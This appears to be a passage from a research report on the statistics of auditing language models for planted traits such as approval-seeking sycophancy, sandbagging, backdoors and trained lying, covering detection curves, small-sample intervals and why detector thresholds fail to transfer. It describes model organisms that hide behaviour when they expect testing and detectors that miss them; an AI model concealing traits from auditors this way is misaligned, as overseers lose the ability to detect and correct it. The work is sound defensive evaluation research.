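No published study appears to give a full detection curve for planted approval motives. That would require models with the motive planted at several measured strengths, controls without it, and a test with a threshold fixed in advance. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and o3 as a progression from supposedly weaker to stronger motives, but did not measure strength separately. Other studies provide partial evidence by varying something other than a planted motive.

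In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used an LLM judge to score 8,830 individual responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge also assessed whether each response refused or complied with the user's request, and a response failed if at least two of three votes recorded compliance.

| Sycophancy level | Responses | Share that failed | Average gap between the highest and lowest of four judges' scores |
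|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 6,429 | 0.30% | 0.14 |
| 2 (mild) | 395 | 4.30% | 1.39 |
| 3 (moderate) | 1,760 | 6.31% | 1.66 |
| 4–5 (severe) | 246 | 95.94% | 0.63 |

The failure rate barely rises until level 3, then rises sharply. The verdict has a sensitivity of 96% for severe sycophancy. If moderate cases count too, sensitivity falls to about 17%, because there are seven times as many moderate cases as severe ones and nearly all of them passed. (The 17% is not Keough's figure.) A single sensitivity figure would therefore depend almost entirely on how severe a case had to be to count.

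Keough reasonably declines to call this a detection failure, because the verdict records whether a model refused, and many of the prompts contained nothing to refuse. When a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", the model called the user a visionary. The response got the maximum score for sycophancy and still passed. The results therefore show how a verdict on refusal changes as sycophancy grows, and a purpose-built sycophancy test may behave differently. The four judges, who scored a sample of 1,200 responses, also disagreed most about moderate cases, so measured doses could be least reliable in the middle range, where a detection curve usually rises fastest.

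Jiang, Li and colleagues compared 17 whole models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (August 2026). They asked each model whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. They then told the model that the user preferred the opposite. The share of answers that switched ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B. Next they trained classifiers to recognise a switched answer from its text alone, without the question or the model's original view.

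The more often a model switched, the easier its switched answers were to recognise. This is slightly surprising, because a classifier that sees one answer at a time doesn't directly benefit when a model gives many sycophantic answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more sycophantic models flatter in a more formulaic way. If so, a higher dose would make sycophantic answers both more common and easier to spot, and a test that counts them would gain from both effects.

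The relationship is loose, however. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the Mistral family, which switched in 40% of cases, but only 0.69 on Gemma, which switched in 30%. It reached 0.65 on the GPT family, although those models switched in only 12%. The models also differ in size, maker and training, any of which could affect how they write. To isolate the effect of implant strength, researchers would have to vary it within one model.

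A study of individual sentences gives mixed support. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that committed it to an answer. He measured a sentence's strength as the difference in the model's accuracy between continuing from just before the sentence and continuing from just after it. Probes on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified these sentences with 72.3% accuracy when the minimum strength was 10 points, and 81.8% when it was 50. On a Llama model, accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% at every minimum strength. These figures understate any difference between weak and strong sentences, because the 10-point group includes every sentence in the 50-point group. They also come from moments of agreement in ordinary models with no planted motive.

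Research on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, comes closest to varying the training data in steps. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on data in which 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were poisoned. Their detector examined only the adapters' weights. In the final test, for each of three model families, it flagged all 50 poisoned adapters and none of the 50 benign ones.

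A perfect score shows only that the detection limit lies below the weakest implants in the test. To find the limit, the researchers would need to lower the poisoning rate until the detector began to miss some implants. They had also trained the detector on the same two kinds of trigger used in the final test. A backdoor that makes a model print "HACKED" in response to a particular string is much simpler than a disposition to seek approval, and may leave a clearer trace in the weights.

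Dose alone may not determine how easy an implant is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted the same harmless quirks in a small model using different training recipes. Wang and colleagues compared two of its organisms, both trained to believe false facts about baking cakes and both showing the quirk about 71% of the time. One still chatted normally, while the other repeated itself. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced terms related to the quirk more often for the organism that chatted normally. Detection at the same dose can therefore differ between recipes, and a curve averaged over recipes might describe none of them well.

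### When a stronger motive is harder to find

The S-shaped formula assumes that detection never falls as the dose rises. This is reasonable for most cracks, because a larger crack usually gives a larger signal, but it may be wrong for an approval motive. If a model has learned that graders dislike flattery, a stronger approval motive could make it flatter less wherever it expects a grader to look.

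Suppose that four model organisms have motives that raise their sycophancy by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points when they don't expect a test, and that those with stronger motives suppress more of it during testing. The last column applies the curve above to the sycophancy that still shows.

| Dose outside testing | Share suppressed under testing | Dose visible to the test | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
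| 10 points | 0% | 10 points | 16% |
| 20 points | 10% | 18 points | 43% |
| 30 points | 50% | 15 points | 31% |
| 40 points | 90% | 4 points | 9% |

The test is most likely to detect the organism with a 20-point motive and least likely to detect the one with the strongest motive. Reporting "the weakest implant that the test finds" would be misleading even if the peak detection rate were above 90%, because readers would assume that stronger implants were easier to detect. An S-shaped curve fitted to these organisms would be nearly flat, suggesting that the test was insensitive to the motive at every strength. Plotting the raw results before fitting a curve would show that detection peaks and then falls.

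No published experiment seems to have increased an approval motive and its concealment together, so nobody knows how common this pattern is. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) varied the concealment training but didn't grade the strength of the implants.

Wang and colleagues audited 163 organisms with medical biases, all of which showed their bias often enough to pass a minimum standard. An auditor that could only converse with the organisms did much better on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Some of the three biases were also easier to find than others, which may explain part of that correlation.

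In an extreme case, Kane and colleagues trained a model organism to endorse flawed arguments only when nobody reviews its answers. Ten attempts to elicit this behaviour failed, and a detection curve for any of them would stay flat however strongly the model showed the behaviour when unreviewed. The researchers could distinguish the model from its control only with their finetuning method.

On ordinary prompts, this organism's excess sycophancy would be close to zero, so a researcher who measured the dose that way would classify the organism as clean and count a correct detection as a false positive. Researchers therefore need to measure the dose under the conditions in which the organism reveals its behaviour, and to record separately how much of that behaviour remains visible during a test. They could then train organisms at every combination of dose and concealment and fit a separate curve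 for each level of concealment. If the strongest motives turned out to be the hardest to find, the report should give both the lowest and the highest dose that the test can detect.

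## How many organisms are enough

The detection curve in the previous section rested on 60 invented organisms. Real checks usually have far fewer, because researchers have to train each organism, confirm its implant and audit it, and with a large model every step is expensive. Five or ten models can still support an error rate, but often only a very rough one. How rough it is depends on the number of models and on how much they have in common. (Calculations in this section are illustrations unless the text credits them to a source.)

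### Exact intervals for a handful of models

If a test flags k of n models, the observed rate is k/n. The true rate is the share it would flag among all models of the same kind, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that finds both ends of a 95% interval directly from the binomial distribution:

lower end = the rate at which k or more flags would occur 2.5% of the time

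upper end = the rate at which k or fewer flags would occur 2.5% of the time

In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors flagged all three benign models, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 100% for the false-positive rate. The lower end is 29% because the chance of three flags out of three is p³, which equals 0.025 when p is 0.292.

The auditors also caught one of the two sandbaggers. If p is the sensitivity, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 0.025 when p is 1.3%. The chance of catching at most one is 1 − p², which equals 0.025 when p is 98.7%. The 95% interval for sensitivity therefore runs from 1% to 99%, which excludes almost no values.

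Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the method assumes that the verdicts are independent, although one team of auditors made them all. A different team might have been more cautious about every model. The auditors flagged none of three benign models in the earlier trial game and three of three in the later one, but this difference could be due to chance. If the true rate were the same in both games, a split this extreme in either direction would occur 10% of the time, given three flags in all.

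The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem and fails badly on counts like these. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Method | 3 of 3 benign models flagged | 1 of 2 sandbaggers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 100% to 100% | −19% to 119% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 29% to 100% | 1% to 99% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 9% to 91% |
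| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 40% to 99% | 9% to 91% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The textbook formula did poorly at small sizes, and even with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the latter are usually wider than necessary. The extra width may be worth accepting for a safety test, since 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

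The n in these formulas is the number of models in one row of the table of outcomes. Anglin (2026) makes the same point about text classifiers in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. If human coders find the trait in 300 of 2,000 texts, the sample size for sensitivity is 300. The made-up test near the start of this report flagged 15 of 20 implanted models and 2 of 20 clean ones. Its sensitivity is 75%, with an interval from 51% to 91%, and its false-positive rate is 10%, with an interval from 1% to 32%.

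### When a test makes no mistakes

Suppose a test passes all n of the clean models it examines. Its false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of n correct passes would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
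| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers, 3/n is a good approximation. The same formula bounds the false-negative rate of a test that catches every implanted model. The backdoor detector in the previous section flagged none of the 50 benign adapters in each model family, so its false-positive rate for any one family could be as high as 5.8%.

To show with 95% confidence that the test's false positive rate is no more than 5%, researchers need 59 clean models if the test flags none of them, but 93 if it flags one.

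Such numbers are hard to reach with human auditors. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors 160 person-hours for the five models in the first phase, or 32 hours per model. At that pace, 59 clean models would take nearly 1,900 person-hours. AI agents cost much less, but they still need 59 clean models to examine. AuditBench's 56 main organisms share one untouched control, because removing the adapter from any of them leaves the same copy of Llama 3.3 70B. The other 58 clean models would have to be sham-trained.

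### Why more runs don't replace more models

Running a test again on the same model is cheap, and published results often count runs. If one run on a model succeeds, however, the next run on it is more likely to succeed too. The within-model correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if two runs on one model agree no more often than runs on different models, and 1 if every run on a given model has the same result. With m runs on each model and a correlation of ρ,

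design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

AuditBench has 56 models with 16 runs each, or 896 runs per tool. If the hit rate is 50% and the correlation between runs on the same model is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10, so the 896 runs carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. The standard error is then 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if all the runs were independent.

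| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 | 56 | 6.7 points |
| 56 | 4 | 224 | 5.6 points |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 5.3 points |
| 56 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.2 points |
| 112 | 8 | 896 | 3.8 points |

After the first few runs on each model, additional runs hardly reduce the error. Spreading the same 896 runs over twice as many models would reduce it more than doing unlimited runs on the original 56.

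The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, though the published results make a high value plausible. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Anyone with the full results could estimate the correlation directly.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to language-model benchmarks, where the clusters are groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On results from Anthropic models, accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. Miller also explains that resampling stops helping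 because repeated answers average away the randomness in a model's response to one question, but not the differences between questions. In a check on organisms, resampling likewise leaves the differences between models.

The mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, the paper resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. The equivalent for organisms is to draw models at random with replacement, include every run on each model drawn, recompute the hit rate, and repeat many times.

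With very few models, correcting the standard error isn't enough to make confidence intervals accurate. Anglin simulated multiple texts by the same people and found that accurate intervals also required the right degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is suitable only when researchers know the variation between clusters well. With 56 models the multiplier rises only to 2.00, but with four it is 3.18.

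### Four deferential models

In AuditBench's most relevant result for sycophancy, the agent identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 with transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor. If all 128 runs were independent, a standard comparison of two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

Each figure, though, comes from the same four models. A sign-flip test accounts for this by using the difference between the two tools on each model. If the tools were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour chat as Petri, so the four signs could fall in 16 equally likely ways. In the two most extreme, all four differences favour the same tool. Even if Petri beat chat on every model, then, the two-sided p-value couldn't go below 2/16, or 0.125. It would take at least six models for the p-value to fall below the customary 0.05.

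The large difference between 17 and 41 successes is good evidence that Petri's transcripts helped the agent on these four models. The sign-flip test concerns other deferential models, and four examples are much weaker evidence about those. With the correlation of 0.6 assumed above, the 41 successes give a hit rate of 64%, plus or minus 60 points.

The 16 runs also repeat only part of the procedure. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model beforehand and saved the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Every later run with this tool used the same 50. Repeating the investigation therefore shows how the agent's use of those conversations varies, but not how much the results would change if Petri generated new ones.

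Deference was also one of 14 behaviours, and readers naturally notice the largest gain. On the animal-welfare models, the agent succeeded less often with Petri (37 of 64 runs) than with chat alone (60). *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison that someone could have reported. With 14 behaviours, the usual correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. A sign-flip test needs at least ten models per behaviour to reach that.

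### Whether variants of one behaviour count separately

The four deferential models share a base model and a one-line description of deference, but differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. Whether they count as four observations depends on the claim the results are meant to support.

| Claim about the test | What counts as one observation | How many AuditBench has per tool |
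|---|---|---|
| It works on these 56 models | A run | 896 |
| It works on new behaviours planted in the same ways | A behaviour | 14 |
| It works on organisms made by new recipes | A recipe | 4 |
| It works on other base models | A base model | 1 in the main results |

The standard error of 5.3 points is too small for the claim about new behaviours, because it is calculated as if the four variants of a behaviour were independent. If two-thirds of the within-model correlation of 0.6 comes from the behaviour and is shared by all four variants, and the rest is specific to each model, the standard error rises to 9.0 points. With 14 behaviours the multiplier is 2.16, so a hit rate of 50% has an interval from about 31% to 69%.

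That interval still treats the 14 behaviours as a random sample, although the researchers chose them by hand. *Pando* (2026) comes closer to random sampling. Each of its organisms makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a decision rule that the researchers drew at random. Results from a sample of these organisms therefore apply to a well-defined population of rules. It's harder to see how to draw approval motives at random, but researchers could at least write a long list of subjects, kinds of user and forms of flattery, and pick random combinations.

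Varying the training recipe can matter as much as varying the behaviour. On AuditBench models that had learned from synthetic documents and had the weaker concealment training, tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered it by between 3 and 4 points. A benchmark with only one of these recipes could have shown the tools either helping or hurting, and adding behaviours wouldn't have revealed that the result depended on the recipe.

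Models trained with the same recipe can also share its faults. A data error made some AuditBench models invent the user's next message. It affected the half of the collection with the stronger concealment training, so a test that reacted to such messages could have recorded up to 28 apparent detections because of that one error.

### How many organisms a comparison needs

Researchers often want to compare two sensitivities, for example to find out whether a test catches fewer masked organisms than unmasked ones. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two true rates and p̄ their average. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, each group needs about

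n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 60% and 90%, the average is 75%. The first term in the brackets is 1.20 and the second is 0.48. The square of their sum is 2.83. Dividing that by 0.09, the squared difference between the rates, gives 31.5, which rounds up to 32 organisms per group.

| Sensitivity in one group | Sensitivity in the other | Organisms needed per group |
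|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 60% | 90% | 32 |
| 70% | 90% | 62 |
| 80% | 90% | 199 |

The formula is an approximation, and a common correction that brings it closer to an exact test raises the required number from 32 to 38. The organisms must also be independent, with one verdict each. If they come in families of similar variants, the required number grows by a factor equal to the design effect.

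A check with ten organisms in each group could therefore detect a large difference, such as 20% against 90%, but would usually miss one between 60% and 90%. Finding "no significant difference" from masking in such a check is therefore weak evidence that masking had no effect.

### Pairing

The easiest way to need fewer organisms is to run both tests on the same ones. Distinguishing sensitivities of 60% and 90% takes 64 organisms if the tests use two separate groups, but only about 25 to 35 if every organism gets both tests. The lower figure applies when the better test detects every organism that the other detects, and the higher figure when their successes are unrelated.

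Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction r. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's formula gives a half.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes another statistics package, also favors paired comparisons. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. By that rule, neither the sandbagging game nor the four deferential models would get an interval. An exact interval would still be valid for such small samples, and its width would show how little evidence there is.

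Researchers can also pair each organism with its own sham-trained control. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, an implant raises the score by 5 points, and scores within a pair correlate at 0.7. Detecting the effect 80% of the time then takes about 63 organisms and 63 unrelated controls, or about 20 matched pairs.

The saving from matched pairs applies only to showing that the implant raises the score. A threshold has to classify each model from that model's score alone. The implant might raise the score by 5 points in every pair, and the test could still have a high error rate if clean models in some pairs score higher than implanted models in others. Estimating that error rate still takes many different clean models.

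Wang and colleagues used matched pairs to isolate the effect of a training recipe. They took 80 organisms from *Pando* and retrained each from the same base model to follow its original decision rule, using preference pairs instead of example answers. The originals scored 85.7% as well as the base model on a test of chat quality, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The organisms whose general abilities improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Comparing two unrelated sets of 80 would have mixed the recipe's effect with differences between the rules.

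### Hierarchical models and their priors

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates each organism's detection rate and the spread between organisms at the same time. In the common beta-binomial version,

θᵢ ~ Beta(a, b)

hitsᵢ ~ Binomial(runsᵢ, θᵢ)

The detection rate of organism i is θᵢ. The average rate across organisms is a/(a + b), and the within-model correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies this type of statistical model to AI evaluations with few trials and shows that the units can be configurations, such as prompt templates, as well as questions. Organisms can be treated as units in the same way.

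The hierarchical model pulls each organism's estimate towards the average, and the pull is stronger when the organisms are more alike. Suppose the average rate is 50% and a test detects one organism in 12 of 16 runs. If the within-model correlation is 0.1, the organisms are fairly similar, and the estimate for this one falls from 75% to 66%. If the correlation is 0.6, the organisms differ so much that the others provide little information about this one, and its estimate falls only to 74%. A hierarchical model therefore helps most when the organisms behave alike.

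In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, a Bayesian model of this type was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. The usual correction for clustering failed when there were few questions. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that it assumed. When the true rates came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones.

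Every Bayesian model also needs a prior, a statement of which values were plausible before the data were collected. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because prior information steadies the estimate for a task with few questions. With only a handful of organisms, however, the prior can largely determine the estimate, as when a test flags none of ten clean models.

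| Belief about the false-positive rate beforehand | 95% upper bound afterwards |
|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 24% |
| Probably low, with an average of 20% | 19% |
| Probably very low, with an average of 5% | 9.8% |

The last two priors are Beta(1, 4) and Beta(1, 19). The 9.8% bound, which comes from Beta(1, 19), matches what the exact method gives for 29 clean models with no false alarms. Only ten of those models exist, and the prior supplies the equivalent of the other 19. Such a prior would be reasonable if it were based on earlier checks of similar models. If it came from the test's designers, a developer would be relying largely on the designers' confidence in their own work. Researchers should report the result under several priors, and if the conclusion changes, they need more organisms.

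### Fitting across doses

Fitting a response curve also makes the estimate at each dose more precise, because it uses results from the other doses. In the earlier example, researchers tested 15 organisms at each of four doses, and the true detection rate at 30 points was 89%. With only the 15 organisms at that dose, they would typically see 13 detections, with an exact interval from 60% to 98%. Fitting the curve to all 60 organisms narrows the interval to about 71% to 96%, roughly what they would get by testing 27 organisms at 30 points.

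The gain depends on the curve having the right shape and requires 60 separately trained organisms. Scaling the adapters of 15 organisms to four strengths would also produce 60 models, but an organism that is unusually hard to detect at one strength will probably be hard to detect at the others. Researchers should therefore treat the four copies of each organism as one cluster.

### What hundreds of cheap adapters can add

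LoRA adapters have made large collections possible. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained 682 organisms in order to teach models to describe their own hidden behaviours. The collection's eight categories include odd habits, backdoors, harmful or benign roles, and deliberately poor performance, but none is devoted to sycophancy. Many of the training sets had only a few hundred to a few thousand examples, and most of the main experiments used the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

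If a test made no mistakes on 682 independent organisms, the upper bound on its false-negative rate would be 0.4%, but it would be 31% if only the eight categories were independent. The true figure would probably lie between the two, but we can't tell where from the organism count alone.

In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments, variety seemed to matter more than volume. Training on 40% of the behaviours in each category gave the same performance on AuditBench as training on all of them. In a smaller Qwen model, increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the success rate on new behaviours of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. These experiments tested organisms as training material, but near-copies are likely to be redundant for estimating error rates too.

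The two uses also require different standards. Some of the 682 organisms never showed their planted behaviour in checks, but the researchers kept them because leaving them in made no significant difference to training. In a count of missed motives, each would be wrongly labelled as having a motive. Despite the size of the collection, Shenoy and colleagues report having no benign model built on Llama 70B to use as a control when they looked for sandbagging.

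Another way to get more organisms is to merge existing ones. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, average the weights of two organisms built on the same base model:

merged weights = λ × (weights of A) + (1 − λ) × (weights of B)

Merging two organisms tends to produce one that shows both behaviours, and it requires no further finetuning. Like Shenoy and colleagues, the researchers who tested merging were training a model to describe what other models had learned. Without merging, the model quickly memorised the organisms in its training set, and its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then declined slightly. When merged organisms made up 75% of the training examples, its success rate on AuditBench was 4.7 percentage points higher. The benefit also tended to be larger when the organisms being examined differed from those in training, for example in adapter size.

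Boëlle and colleagues' merging method is promising for building a detector, but it adds little evidence about the detector's accuracy. Twenty organisms can form 190 pairs, but if each merged organism's test score is the average of its parents' scores, the mean over all 190 equals the mean over the original 20 and is just as uncertain. Merging can also weaken both parents' behaviours, so researchers would have to measure the dose again. They also should not use a merged organism for scoring if either parent helped to tune the test.

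Boëlle and colleagues also used a much larger collection of 4,760 small organisms built on Gemma 3 1B. Each behaves like a fan of a certain topic, such as Star Wars, when a prompt begins with a secret phrase. A test that made no errors on any of them would have an upper bound of 0.06% on its error rate, but only for organisms of this kind made from the same template.

Suppose a test's sensitivity averages 80% across combinations of base model and recipe, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with 682 organisms from one combination, the standard error for a new combination's expected sensitivity is at least 15 points, whatever the results on those organisms.

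With only 32 organisms, spread evenly over eight combinations, the standard error is about 8 points. For researchers with 682 organisms from a single combination, the usual formula would give a standard error of 1.5 points, about a tenth of the real one. Their data would not show that this is too low, because a single combination contains no information about how much combinations differ.

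## Whether thresholds carry over from planted to production models

All the organisms in these collections have traits that somebody planted. If a production model has an approval motive, it acquired it in ordinary training, from a large mixture of text, ratings and tasks. A developer who applies a threshold set on organisms to a production model assumes that this difference hardly affects the scores. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because no production model's motives are known. Researchers have instead changed how a trait gets into a model, or tested a detector on unfamiliar data, and measured how the errors changed.

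### Shifted scores and lost separation

A threshold can fail because all the scores shift. If production models generally score higher than organisms, the old threshold will flag too many clean production models. It can also fail because production models with the motive score much like those without it.

Suppose that clean controls average 5 on a test and implanted organisms average 17, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The table applies a threshold of 12 to these models and to two imaginary populations of production models. (Calculations in this section are illustrations unless the text credits them to a source.)

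| Population | Average score, clean | Average score, with the motive | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms and controls | 5 | 17 | 4% | 11% | 0.98 |
| Production models, all scores 6 points higher | 11 | 23 | 40% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Production models, motive barely affects the score | 5 | 8 | 4% | 84% | 0.70 |

Raising the threshold to 18 restores the original error rates when the scores are shifted, but no threshold restores them when the motive barely affects the score. To still catch 89% of the models with the motive in that case, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 3, which would flag 69% of the clean models.

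Lost separation is also harder to notice than a shift. On a sample of clean production models, the shifted test would flag far too many. The test that had lost its separation would flag the expected 4%, and a developer might conclude that the threshold had carried over well.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it falls only when the test gets worse at separating models with the motive from models without it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, also falls when the threshold is in the wrong place. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what went wrong.

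### Lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

The most useful measurements of both figures concern lying rather than sycophancy. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lie. They used system prompts to make models lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, and they trained their 13 organisms to deny a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately failing at maths.

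The Apollo probe reads a model's internal activity while it answers. The Did-You-Lie probe reads that activity while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it just lied. A third detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Best balanced accuracy possible on trained lies (estimate) |
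|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The last column is this report's calculation, not Cooney and colleagues'. It converts each AUROC into the balanced accuracy that the best possible threshold would give, assuming that both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal variance. The same conversion reproduces their results on prompted lies to within 0.03.

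By this estimate, about half of the Apollo probe's drop comes from lost separation, and a better threshold could recover the other half. Lost separation accounts for nearly all of the Did-You-Lie probe's drop and about three-quarters of the drop for the unrelated questions. These shares are rough because the figures are medians over several model organisms.

The Apollo probe's threshold was badly placed even though the researchers retrained the probe and reset the threshold for each model organism. They set it to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Honest answers to questions about hidden behaviour may score quite differently, so a threshold set on one kind of honest answer can be wrong for another.

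The comparison between prompted and trained lies changes both the subject of the lies and how the model came to tell them. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues took one type of organism, which believes it knows the user's gender and denies it, and recreated it by giving an untrained model the same instructions in a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance at their thresholds, so an unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that its drop on the trained one came from the training. A sycophancy threshold could likewise fail on a production model just because the model flatters people about different things, however its motive arose.

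A threshold can also be wrong on the data its designers used. The original report on the Apollo probe gave a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method was to average the token scores in each answer and set the threshold on those averages, but the code set it on individual token scores pooled across answers. Setting the threshold as described, with no change to the probe, lowered the detection rate on a role-playing dataset to 73.2%.

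In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) also trained probes to detect lying, using MASK, a set of about 1,000 prompts that pressure models to deceive. They then tested the probes on DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant may lie to a user to hide information in its system prompt. At a detection rate of 90%, the probes for Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. Probes trained on DolusChat itself flagged less than 3% in all models with more than a billion parameters. The Llama probes transferred better, though their false-positive rates also rose.

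Changing who wrote the answers had a similar effect. When the researchers trained a probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama on text by other writers and applied it to the model's own answers, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the additional false positives to a lower AUROC, so a new threshold alone would not have solved the problem. A sycophancy test tuned on sample conversations written by one model could fail in the same way when used on another.

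### Traits that were there first

The closest evidence on moving from planted to production models comes from introspection adapters, which Shenoy and colleagues trained to make a model describe its own unusual behaviours when asked. They normally train the adapter on variants of an ordinary Llama model and apply it to another variant that has learned something new. A production model's approval motive, however, would already be in the model the variants are made from.

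To imitate this, the researchers started from an AuditBench model that praises Anthropic researchers uncritically, made variants of it with other behaviours, and trained an adapter to report only those other behaviours. They did the same with a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The adapters reported the original behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same two behaviours to an ordinary Llama after training the adapter.

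The drop would make a large difference if the threshold stayed fixed. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions and flags a model if more than 15 answers report the behaviour. If the answers are independent, a model that reports it 24% of the time will be flagged in about 98% of audits, and one that reports it 9% of the time in about 2%. Lowering the threshold so that more than four such answers trigger a flag would catch the 9% model in about 95% of audits.

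Whether the lower threshold would be usable depends on how often the auditor would flag clean models. If the adapter wrongly attributed the behaviour to a clean model in 1% of answers, the auditor would flag that model less than 1% of the time, but at 8% of answers it would flag the model about 90% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues found that the two models never reported their behaviours without the adapter, but this doesn't show how often the adapter would report those behaviours in a clean model. It would probably do so rarely, because both behaviours are unlike those it had learned to report. In that case the drop is mostly a shift, and recalibration could help. The original behaviours were still planted, though, and a motive that emerged over a full course of training could be harder to report.

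For more familiar behaviours, the adapters often produce false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied one to the two sandbaggers from the UK AI Security Institute's game, 33.0% of answers reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. Many of the behaviours reported for the original Llama came from the adapter's training set. Including models with benign roles in training lowered the average rate at which adapters identified the more harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, so a threshold set for one version of an adapter may be wrong for the next.

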